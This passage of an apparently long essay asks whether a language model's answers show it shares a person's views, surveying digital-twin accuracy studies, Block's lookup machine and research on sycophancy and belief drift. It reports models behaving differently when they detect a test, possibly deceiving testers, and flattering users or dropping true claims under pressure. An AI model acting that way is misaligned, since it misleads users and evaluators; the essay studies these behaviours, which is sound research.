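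Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are new to the models, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to vary the details of each question. Some changes should affect the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine when it protects a surprise party. Other changes should make no difference, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Ana could vary the details of the car plan in the same way. The model's answer should change as hers does if she adds the study about traffic moving east, and stay the same if she changes the mayor's name.

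Even the format of a question can affect a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. If Ana had used only one format, part of her match with the model might have come from the labels.

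May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, although he thinks future ones might be. But his complaint that adequate tests don't exist seems to support only the weaker conclusion that we don't yet know whether current systems are competent. Ana's question is slightly different from his. A competent model could weigh all the relevant considerations and still disagree with her, while a model that copied her prejudices would match her without being competent. But she too has reason to vary the details, because she needs to know which facts the model's answer depends on.

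### Ana knows Ben only by his behaviour too

Someone might object that if a sample of answers doesn't settle what the model's dispositions are, it doesn't settle what Ben's are either. Ana has never looked inside Ben's head, and he has answered far fewer questions for her than the model could.

That is true, but Ana knows enough about Ben to consider some possibilities much likelier than others. He has lungs, walks the same streets and went to a school much like hers. Because of these similarities, when he says that he wants cleaner air, she can infer that he will still want it tomorrow and that he would object to a diesel generator under his window. This method fails where their circumstances differ. Ana doesn't own a café, so she never guessed that he was thinking about tables on the pavement.

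A model has some of this background indirectly, because it learned from human writing. It will therefore reproduce many of the usual connections between opinions, but Ana doesn't know which ones or when they fail. But she can test the model in ways Ben wouldn't tolerate. She can ask it thousands of questions, start again without it remembering the first round, and change one detail at a time. With enough careful testing, she might come to know its dispositions on some topics better than she knows Ben's.

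Most users won't do that. They will see a few answers and guess the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses, which they describe with a "human generalization function". In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

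For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, but the revisions they did make followed a pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the judgements and tested it on new pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, the model identified the pair that had about 81 per cent of the time.

People's guesses about what a model would get right could be badly wrong. In three cases, people who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer a second one correctly, but it failed. It worked out an economic quantity, then failed at basic arithmetic. It tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in a nearly identical one. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then failed to say which of two acts was clearly wrong, when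 one was a stabbing and the other was taking away a child's games for skipping school.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched what each could do, using their small model to stand in for the people. GPT-4 scored best when users would rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong. It scored worst when users had to be 99 per cent sure, though the scores at that level were very close. They suggest this is because larger models can create false confidence.

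These models are several generations old, and the survey asked about correct answers rather than shared opinions. Vafa and colleagues liken such guesses to the way we judge another person's expertise, but they did not measure how their respondents judge people. However, they also prove a more general result that applies to Ana. A model that gets more questions right can still be worse for its user if its successes lead her to use it for the wrong questions. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model's successes may trust it with all of mathematics and end up with more errors than with the first. Similarly, a model that matches Ana on more questions could represent her less well if the extra matches persuade her to let it fill in the wrong half of the form.

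### What if the whole table matched?

Block's best-known example is meant to show that even if Ana could check every row, she would not have settled whether the model thinks. He imagines programmers who store in a machine every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they give that party a definite personality, perhaps that of Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and prints its fourth.

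The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. He compares it to a man called Jones, who seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and passing each one's moves to the other.

Block adds that the programmers could use a theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The machine would then match her in every possible hour of conversation. If he is right that it still wouldn't be thinking, then nothing a system says or would say can prove that it thinks. This goes further than the argument about Ana's form, which showed only that matching answers don't establish matching dispositions. In Block's example, the machine doesn't think even though its conversational dispositions match Aunt Bertha's completely.

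The example does not show that language models work like this. Block estimates that the list would need roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He says the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A real model has room for only a tiny fraction of such a list, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way.

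A smaller version of the worry is more realistic. Block suggests that a hybrid with relatively few stored conversations and a set of tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. A language model might recall its answers to familiar questions and work out the rest by other means. If Ana had written a newspaper column about the car plan, and the model had learned it in training, its yes could just be repeating hers. She would then have no more reason to feel confirmed than if she had reread the column.

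### Which differences in mechanism would count?

Many philosophers accept functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it leads to. Different mechanisms can play the same role, so on this view the model could share Ana's belief while working quite differently inside. A functionalist can still deny that Block's machine has beliefs, because it only looks up the next sentence, and nothing in it combines with other states to produce new conclusions, as a belief does.

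Block, too, thinks that many inner differences don't prevent something from being intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose psychology works differently. One species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into logical notation. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of inner process, such as looking up stored replies, does not count as thinking.

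Marr's three levels of description can help sort these cases. From top to bottom, they are the task, the procedure and the physical parts. Two shopkeepers who add up the same bill, one on paper and the other on an abacus, perform the same task but use different procedures and different physical parts.

A difference between Ana and the model only at the bottom level, neurons in one and chips in the other, would not matter by itself, but a difference at the top level, in the question each is answering, would. Suppose Ana is working out what would be best for the city, while the model is working out which answer the questioner would like. The model may agree with Ana every time she asks, but it will probably give the taxi driver a different answer.

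The middle level is harder to judge. Ana may picture the streets, while the model manipulates vectors in a way that nobody could picture. If both give the same weight to the same considerations, a functionalist can say that they share the belief and even the reasons for it. If the model only retrieves a stored answer, Block would say that it has no view to share. Many processes lie between these two, and they often produce different mistakes. The shopkeeper with the abacus may knock a bead, while the one with the paper may forget to carry a digit. Knowing how the model reached its answers would help Ana choose which unusual questions to try.

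### Testing whether a disposition lasts

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies a similar argument to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their developers intend. A model that refuses a harmful request during a test may have a stable grasp of why the request is harmful, but it may also have learned to refuse whenever something looks like a test, or be deceiving the testers. Zare therefore argues that researchers should look for dispositions that last when the wording, the evaluator and the incentives change, not just for good outputs under the conditions tested.

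Zare takes the idea from Aristotle, who distinguished a virtuous person from a self-controlled one. Both may do the right thing, but the self-controlled person has to overcome a contrary desire. Suppose Ben loves driving to his café and votes for the closure only because he thinks he should. Ana, who has no desire to drive there, votes the same way. Someone who saw only their ballots could not tell them apart, but a wet winter without a car might turn Ben against the plan.

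Zare proposes looking for such differences by temporarily altering a model's internal activations. If the original response returns afterwards, even in new situations, this is some evidence of a stable disposition. The test also needs a comparison system that gave the same answers beforehand but produced them in a different way. For Ana, this could mean comparing a model trained on her writing with one merely told to answer as she would. If both recover equally well, the test has failed to tell them apart. The paper is a preprint and reports no results from this test.

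A bad disposition can be as stable as a good one, so recovery would not show that the disposition is good. But Ana wants to know whether the model is like her, so stability matters even where she is wrong. She could try a rough version of this test on Ben by letting his brother, who hates the plan, argue with him for a month. After the brother goes home, she can ask Ben again without reminding him of what he used to say.

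## How closely can a model reproduce one person's answers?

Ana still has to fill in the city's consultation form, and she wonders how often a model would answer as she would. Researchers have measured this on real people by building digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and instructed to answer as that person. The assistant Ana asked about the car plan answered as its usual persona, whereas a twin is built to predict what she would say.

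### How researchers build a twin

Most twins are ordinary models with a long prompt. The researchers collect material about Ana, add a question she has already answered, and instruct the model to pick the option she would pick. They keep her answer out of the prompt and compare it with the model's afterwards. The material may be an interview transcript, her answers to a long questionnaire, or her old messages. Ten years of messages are usually too many for one prompt, so a program can search them and add only the few that seem most relevant to the question, which is called retrieval.

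Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. Researchers can train a model on Ana's own messages, which mostly teaches it how she writes. They can also train it on many other people's interviews and survey answers, so that it learns to predict a person's answers from their interview, and then give it Ana's interview.

### What a score means

Suppose Ana answers a long survey about city life twice, two weeks apart. She gives the same answer to 75 per cent of the questions, which is her self-agreement. Her AI twin matches her first set of answers on 60 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about Ana and always picked the other respondents' most common answer would match her on 58 per cent, which is the majority baseline.

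Many researchers divide the twin's score by the person's self-agreement, since it seems unfair to expect a twin to match Ana better than she matches herself. Here that gives 60 ÷ 75, or 80 per cent, but the majority answer would get 58 ÷ 75, or 77 per cent. We can also calculate how much of the gap between the majority baseline and Ana's self-agreement the twin closes. It closes 2 of the 17 points, or about 12 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the second is much more informative about whether the twin has learned anything about Ana in particular.

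Self-agreement is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. Suppose Ana wavers about night buses and says yes four times out of five. Two of her answers, given independently, will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always says yes will match her 80 per cent of the time. Her measured self-agreement could also be too high if she remembers what she wrote two weeks ago and repeats it.

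### Twins that answer surveys

Park, Zou and colleagues built the best-known twins, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They recruited 1,052 American adults to reflect the population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society, improvising follow-up questions. The participants then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the measures.

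The original version of this work became known for a score of 85 per cent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this score was normalised, so the twins reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants repeated their own. Twins built from demographic facts alone scored about 70 per cent on the same scale. The latest version of the paper uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw figures for 150 survey questions. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

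| What the prediction uses | Matches the person | Divided by self-agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
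| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

These twins did far better than Ana's invented one. With an interview alone, their accuracy was halfway between that of guessing the majority answer and the person's own consistency in repeating their answers. Demographic facts added almost nothing. The fine-tuned model did best, but only it had trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting.

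Some of this success is less interesting because the interviews already state or imply the answers. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. They removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview, but an answer can still come up while someone is talking about something else. In one of their examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school. The model can reasonably infer that she probably has no supervisor at work without drawing on her opinions.

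The extra data also didn't help the twins predict choices in money games, where players decide such things as how much of a sum to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with survey data and a two-hour interview about the participant's life missed the participants' choices by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the group's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

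### From the opinions it has to the ones it lacks

When nobody has asked Ana about a topic, her twin has to infer her answer from her opinions on other topics. This is easy if the questions are similar. Ma and Powell's *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* tests whether a model can also do it when the questions are dissimilar. They had 376 Americans rate 64 statements on many topics. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, although the two statements are about different subjects.

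GPT-4o's predictions reflected such connections. Ma and Powell compared how strongly all 2,016 pairs of opinions were correlated in the predictions and among the participants, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.80. The correlation was still 0.77 when they kept only pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. But GPT-4o exaggerated the connections. Among people, the correlations between opinions ran from -0.65 to 0.76, while many of the model's were close to -1 or 1. A twin that exaggerated them in this way might predict that Ana, who wants a car-free centre, holds every opinion that usually goes with that one, including support for cycle lanes, which she can't stand.

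How much Ana's other opinions help may depend on the subject. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested whether nine small open models could predict if users of a debate website would agree with a given statement. Guessing would score roughly 50. The models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with the user's earlier positions and 57.8 with both. Earlier positions helped more on sport and entertainment. On politics and religion, most of the improvement came from demographics, and earlier positions added comparatively little. These models are weak by present standards, and the best of them reached only 63.5. Still, a car ban is a political question, so a model could get Ana's answer right by treating her as a typical member of her group.

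### Twins that meet new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used existing twins, each built from one American's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. These twins had scored 72 per cent in an earlier test, or 88 per cent after division by self-agreement. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

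The researchers scored how close the answers were instead of counting exact matches. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833. This measure is generous, since random answers scored 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with a few demographic facts, and 0.748 with all the information, including hundreds of the person's answers. The difference of 0.002 between the last two scores is too small to distinguish from chance.

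The full twins were better than the demographic twins at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. The correlation averaged 0.197 for full twins and 0.145 for demographic twins. Correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. In one of their examples, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. This would help a researcher who wants to know which of two residents is keener on the car plan, but it wouldn't help Ana with her form.

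The "funhouse mirrors" of the title are five distortions. First, the twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no information than to its own human's. Second, the twins were stereotyped, since the full twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic twins. Third, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Fourth, the twins' answers were ideologically skewed. For instance, they expressed more trust in people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their humans' answers did. Fifth, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed, and tended to be correct on factual questions that real participants got wrong.

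Peng and colleagues found almost no gain in accuracy from detailed personal data, whereas Park and colleagues found a large one. The choice of model may be part of the reason. Most of the funhouse results come from GPT-4.1, and other models available at the time did no better. Park and colleagues repeated one of the funhouse tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their interview-and-survey twins agreed with the actual person on 73 per cent of survey questions and with a generic twin on 64 per cent, so they had moved towards the individual. The spread of answers also improved, from 70 per cent of the human figure for twins based on demographics to 87 per cent for the interview-and-survey twins.

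The studies also used different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard attitude survey, partly from other answers to the same survey. The questions in the funhouse studies were about things like a new app or an unfamiliar article, which the 500 earlier questions may barely have covered. I suspect this difference matters at least as much as the choice of model, because the twins were too rational in the money games even with Claude Opus 5.5, and more data about the person did not fix that.

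Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, help explain how a digital twin can score well and still fail to capture how a person differs from others. They distinguish two correlations. One compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. The other compares many people's answers with their twins' on a single question. In their tests, the first was usually much higher. On 17 reasoning and decision tasks, the single-question correlations were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random.

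Nearly everyone likes parks and dislikes traffic jams. If a twin rates parks high and traffic jams low, its answers will correlate well with Ana's across the questionnaire, but they would correlate just as well with her neighbours' answers.

Zhang and Ma also found that the twins were more rational than people. People's estimates of the number of African countries tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, but three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in at least 93 per cent of cases. In a scenario where about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine, no more than 9.4 per cent of twins refused it under any model for which Zhang and Ma report a rate. Ana's twin might therefore reason better than Ana, which would make its answers less like hers.

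Their last test checked whether each item on a personality questionnaire contributes to the total score for a trait, such as openness, in the same way for twins as for people. On one questionnaire no set of twins passed, and on another they passed only in part. Equal scores for openness might therefore come from quite different answers, much as Ana and Ben can both answer yes, one because of asthma and the other because of café tables.

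### Twins that face dilemmas

An interview can reveal much about what a person values without revealing which value she would give up. In Su, Liu and Hu's *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked each person ten questions about matters such as their fears, relationships and conflicts of values, and then three to five follow-up questions about whatever seemed unclear or characteristic. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, including one about a friend who keeps cancelling plans and one about a suspect against whom there is insufficient evidence. None of the dilemmas has a correct answer, and most offer four options.

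GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers. Its accuracy was 0.400 with the full transcript, and 0.392 when it had no information about the person and was told to answer as an ordinary respondent. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. An hour of personal conversation made no measurable difference. The follow-up questions didn't help, nor did replacing the transcript with a summary. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the fixed questions worked about as well as the tailored ones (0.394 against 0.402).

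Su and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 453 wrong predictions with the transcripts to see whether the transcripts lacked the necessary information or GPT-5 had failed to use it. In 85 per cent of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. In the rest, GPT-5 had missed the relevant passage, failed to combine several passages, or drawn the wrong conclusion from the right one. When it drew the wrong conclusion, it tended to predict that people would follow rules and keep the peace. For example, it predicted that people would talk things through with the friend who kept cancelling, when they had chosen to withdraw or set a limit.

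An auditor who knows the right answer may judge the evidence differently, so Su and colleagues also had Claude read the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions. Claude found relevant material for 52 per cent of the combinations of person and dilemma, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 out of 782. Where it found relevant material, the option the transcript seemed to favour matched the person's actual choice 35 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the majority answer.

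The transcripts did contain some information about personality, though. GPT-5 also guessed each participant's Myers-Briggs type, one of sixteen personality types, with two guesses per person. One of the guesses was right for 32.6 per cent of participants when it used the ten main answers, and for 54.3 per cent when it also used the follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies by which they decide. An interviewer would soon learn, for example, that Ana wants clean air and worries about the poorer district to the east, but neither fact settles what she will say when closing the centre sends the exhaust there.

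The study is small, and most of its participants were between 20 and 30. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of the full transcript over no information runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.1, so a modest benefit is possible. The personality result is less certain, because it rests on guesses that improved for 14 people and got worse for 4. Language models did all the auditing, and although a second model largely agreed with the first, no person settled their disagreements. A weaker result with another predictor, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, suggests that GPT-5 was not the only cause of the problem.

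A more serious gap is that nobody answered the same dilemmas twice, so we don't know how often participants would repeat their own answers. Five pairs of questions posed roughly the same trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same side in only 32.6 per cent of them. That figure probably understates their consistency, because some options had no counterpart in the other question and a person may have good reason to treat two similar cases differently. But if people would repeat only half of their answers to such dilemmas, a score of 0.40 leaves much less room for improvement than it seems to. It would also have been useful to have a friend of each participant make the same predictions, since a friend might do no better than someone who always guessed the majority answer.

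I think this result is compatible with that of Park and colleagues. The shorter interview is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each transcript at random, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The type of question is a better explanation. A survey item often asks for an attitude that the person has held for years and may well have mentioned in the interview, whereas a dilemma makes her choose between two of her attitudes, which she may never have had to do before.

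Using a chatbot for a long time may not solve this either. A member of the research team who was also a participant asked an assistant with months of stored memories to predict the same 25 answers. It scored 0.388, while GPT-5, using the transcript, scored 0.628 for the same person. This result is only anecdotal, because it comes from one person and the assistant had seen some of the study's materials.

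### Strangers and friends

All of these scores are based on answers to fixed questions. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who knew someone could pick out that person's words. A volunteer contributed more than 72,000 private messages spanning about ten years. The researchers built several twins from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned some on the messages, gave some the ability to search the messages for relevant passages, and used both methods for some. The volunteer and the twins answered 60 prompts, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Judges ranked the answers to each prompt by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

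Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer ranked one twin's answers above the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first more often than any twin's. The strangers could judge only whether an answer suited someone with the volunteer's education and work history, and a model is good at producing such answers. The friends also knew which of several plausible answers the volunteer would give. So an assistant that sounds like Ana to the council's clerk may not sound like her to Ben.

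Of the two ways of building a twin, fine-tuning mainly captured how the volunteer wrote, while searching the messages did more to capture opinions and preferences. The twins that combined both did best with the friends. The methods could also produce different answers about the same person. When asked about favourite films and programmes, a fine-tuned twin named mysteries and science fiction, one that searched the messages named action and fantasy, and a combined twin named science fiction, though one person might like all of these.

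It is also unclear how much the friends were judging opinions. In answer to one prompt, the volunteer preferred big cities to small ones because of the people one meets there. The two twins that the friends ranked next also preferred big cities. The friends may have recognised the volunteer's reason or only the phrasing, so a twin can fail this test while giving the same opinion as the volunteer. The study also had only one volunteer, seven friends and a model with 7 billion weights, far smaller than the models most people now use. A larger model might have fooled the friends as well.

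### What a score says about shared belief

Suppose Ana's twin matched her on 75 per cent of items, well above the majority baseline of 58 per cent. This would show that the twin contains, or can work out, a lot of information about her opinions, but not that it holds them. The taxi driver has argued with Ana about the car plan for months and could probably fill in the whole form as she would, while disagreeing with every answer. The twin is in a similar position, because its instructions are to answer as Ana.

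In the survey study, Park and colleagues also predicted the answers with decision trees, a conventional statistical method that sorts people by a series of simple questions. Using demographics and the other survey answers, the trees matched the participants on 72.6 per cent of items, while the best twin without fine-tuning matched them on 72.8 per cent. Nobody would say that the trees share the participants' beliefs, so the score alone is no reason to say that the twin does. Someone who thinks it does needs other evidence, such as how the twin argues or what it does when Ana's circumstances change.

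If Ana wants to know whether the model agrees with her, she should ask for its own view without telling it hers. The majority baseline then matters less, because we use it to check whether a twin has learned about her in particular. If the model thinks that the buses should run on time, it shares that belief with Ana, even though almost everyone in her city holds it too. A model could also share most of Ana's opinions and still be a poor twin, because it fails to reproduce her few unusual ones.

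A bad score doesn't show that the model disagrees with her, either. The interview may have contained nothing that favoured her answer over another, as in most of the errors that Su and colleagues examined. The twin may also have shifted her answer towards the typical one for a woman of her age and education. Or Ana's own answers may be unstable. If she would say yes to the night buses this week and no the next, for no reason she could name, then on the dispositional view she has no settled belief about them that Ben or the model could share.

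## Does the model's view survive a change of asker, wording or stakes?

The assistant that said yes to the car plan had no instructions to answer as Ana, but it may still have been echoing her. Sycophancy is the main other explanation for an answer that matches hers, and Ana can test for it without knowing how the model works inside.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation is that developers train assistants on people's rankings of answers, and people may rank an answer higher because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave this idea early support. The researchers described pairs of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Its predictions were correct for about 71 per cent of pairs not used to fit it. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer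 that matched the user's beliefs.

Newer measurements suggest that human approval is only part of the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices. In votes that users cast on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28 per cent of the time and less agreeable 20 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreeable answers was also often strongest where the user was right, and so where agreeing was appropriate.

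If rankings were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic once developers start training on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models that have saved copies from each stage of training. In its opinion test, users described their background and beliefs, then asked which of two positions the model supported on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The base models took the user's side about 72 per cent of the time. After training on sample replies, but before any training on rankings, they did so 80 to 92 per cent of the time. The finished models reached 92 to 94 per cent. Across this test and two others, training on rankings raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. But one model's score on the opinion test rose by 12 points at a stage after the training on rankings, so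 the sample replies are not the whole cause either.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that studies of sycophancy disagree partly because they measure two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Every base model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. The base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected to it, but all the versions with further training did. Ana should therefore check what the model says both when it already has her opinion and when she objects to its answer.

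### Asking from both sides

To test the first behaviour, Ana needs three versions of one question. The neutral version is "Should the city close its centre to cars? Answer yes or no and give your main reason." The second adds only "I want it closed", and the third adds only "I want it kept open". She asks each version twenty times, because sampling can change a single answer, and starts a new conversation each time with the app's memory switched off. Here are four invented sets of results, showing how many of the twenty answers to each version were yes.

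| Neutral | "I want it closed" | "I want it kept open" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | 17 | The model favours closure, as Ana does |
| 10 | 19 | 1 | It has no settled view and echoes the user |
| 18 | 19 | 5 | It leans towards closure but gives way to opponents |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | It leans against closure but agrees with supporters |

If Ana's first message revealed her opinion, she would probably have heard yes in all four cases. The cases differ in what the model tells people who are neutral or opposed. Ben could show any of these patterns too.

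Yang and colleagues describe a similar existing dataset of 1,591 pairs of posts about personal conflicts. The posts in each pair tell the same story from opposite sides. A model that clears the narrator of blame in both posts has sided with whoever was telling the story.

Some movement towards the user's opinion is reasonable. If Ana says that she is a traffic engineer and has studied the plan, her opinion is evidence, and Ben should give it some weight too. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, even base models moved further towards an answer when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. So in the test, Ana should state only her preference, without credentials or arguments.

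A model's view can also shift without changing its usual answer. Suppose the model says yes 90 per cent of the time when the question is neutral, which is odds of 9 to 1. When Ana says she wants the centre kept open, it says yes 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. Her remark has divided the odds by six, but the usual answer is still yes. If the model had started at 70 per cent, the same shift would have taken it down to 28 per cent and changed its usual answer to no. Yao and colleagues therefore measure separately how far ahead an answer was at the start and how much of that lead a remark removed, because a model that rarely changes its answer may just have started with a large lead.

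Models often soften a view without reversing it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' independent judgements of an opinion with their replies to the person who holds it. Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8 per cent of cases, Claude in 17.6 per cent and GPT-4o in 13.2 per cent. Full reversals from disagreement to agreement were rare or absent. GPT-5 often switched to taking no position. Ana should count "there is a strong case for it" and "it depends" separately from yes, because the model may only be being polite.

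The model's reasons can match Ana's preference even when its verdict doesn't. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Opening replies from 54 other models were about as one-sided on average, with no clear trend over time. So if Ana mentioned her preference first, the model's mention of cleaner air and safer streets is weak evidence that it shares her reasons. However, people who used the chatbot made choices that were closer together than those of people who had no chat, rather than moving further in the direction they already favoured, probably because the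 advice also contained useful information.

An assistant's memory can reveal Ana's opinion even when her question doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that called for correction, rose by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, and a long analytical text lowered it slightly. So an assistant that has stored months of Ana's complaints about parking may never get a neutral question from her, however she words it.

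### What a long conversation does

A model that passes the test in a fresh conversation could still change its position later, as Ana argues with it or gives it more to read. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, let them talk or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7 per cent when the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information.

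Reading had smaller effects. Geng and colleagues asked models about issues such as gun control before and after giving them political books and other long texts, up to 80,000 words at a time. Grok 4 changed its answer in 27.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5 per cent. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers when it did its own web research instead, so random variation probably doesn't explain most of its changes after reading.

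Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 still shifted when the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. A text's general slant seems to have mattered more than what it said about the issue. An assistant that spends an afternoon editing leaflets for Ana's cycling club might therefore move towards the car plan even if no leaflet mentions it.

People's views drift too. The persuasion methods in this study, which included appeals to shared values and to empathy, came from research on changing people's political opinions. The study has no human group, so we can't tell whether Ben would have moved more or less than GPT-5. But if his brother persuades him, Ben will probably still be against the plan the next morning, whereas the model will usually return to its original position in its next conversation.

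Few people would stop believing that the Earth is round because they lost an argument about it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla looked for claims that models hold as firmly. They challenged models on five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Moon landings happened, in conversations of up to 20 turns. They appealed to friendship, said that the model only repeated its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the claims themselves.

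All eight models tested in October 2025 eventually endorsed a false claim or declined to judge it, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight newer models tested in February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship but still gave in to sceptical arguments. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of statistics, then conceded that they could not be sure of anything, and finally withdrew their claim.

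This standard is very strict because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so even once. The result therefore does not show how often models give way. They expect people would say "I can't answer that, but I still believe it" more often than models do, but they did not test any people. They also left out moral and political claims, which are closer to Ana's question.

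Ana's own view of the car plan isn't a core belief either, and she would give it up for a good reason. For a dispositional match, the model should give up the view in response to the same things she would, and otherwise keep it. Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named another answer, most of the models with further training dropped answers they had held firmly about as often as answers they had held loosely, which doesn't look like what a reasonable person would do. Ana could check for this by asking the model how sure it is, objecting without giving a reason, and seeing whether it keeps the answers it said it was sure of any longer than the others.

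### Does a stated view predict a choice?

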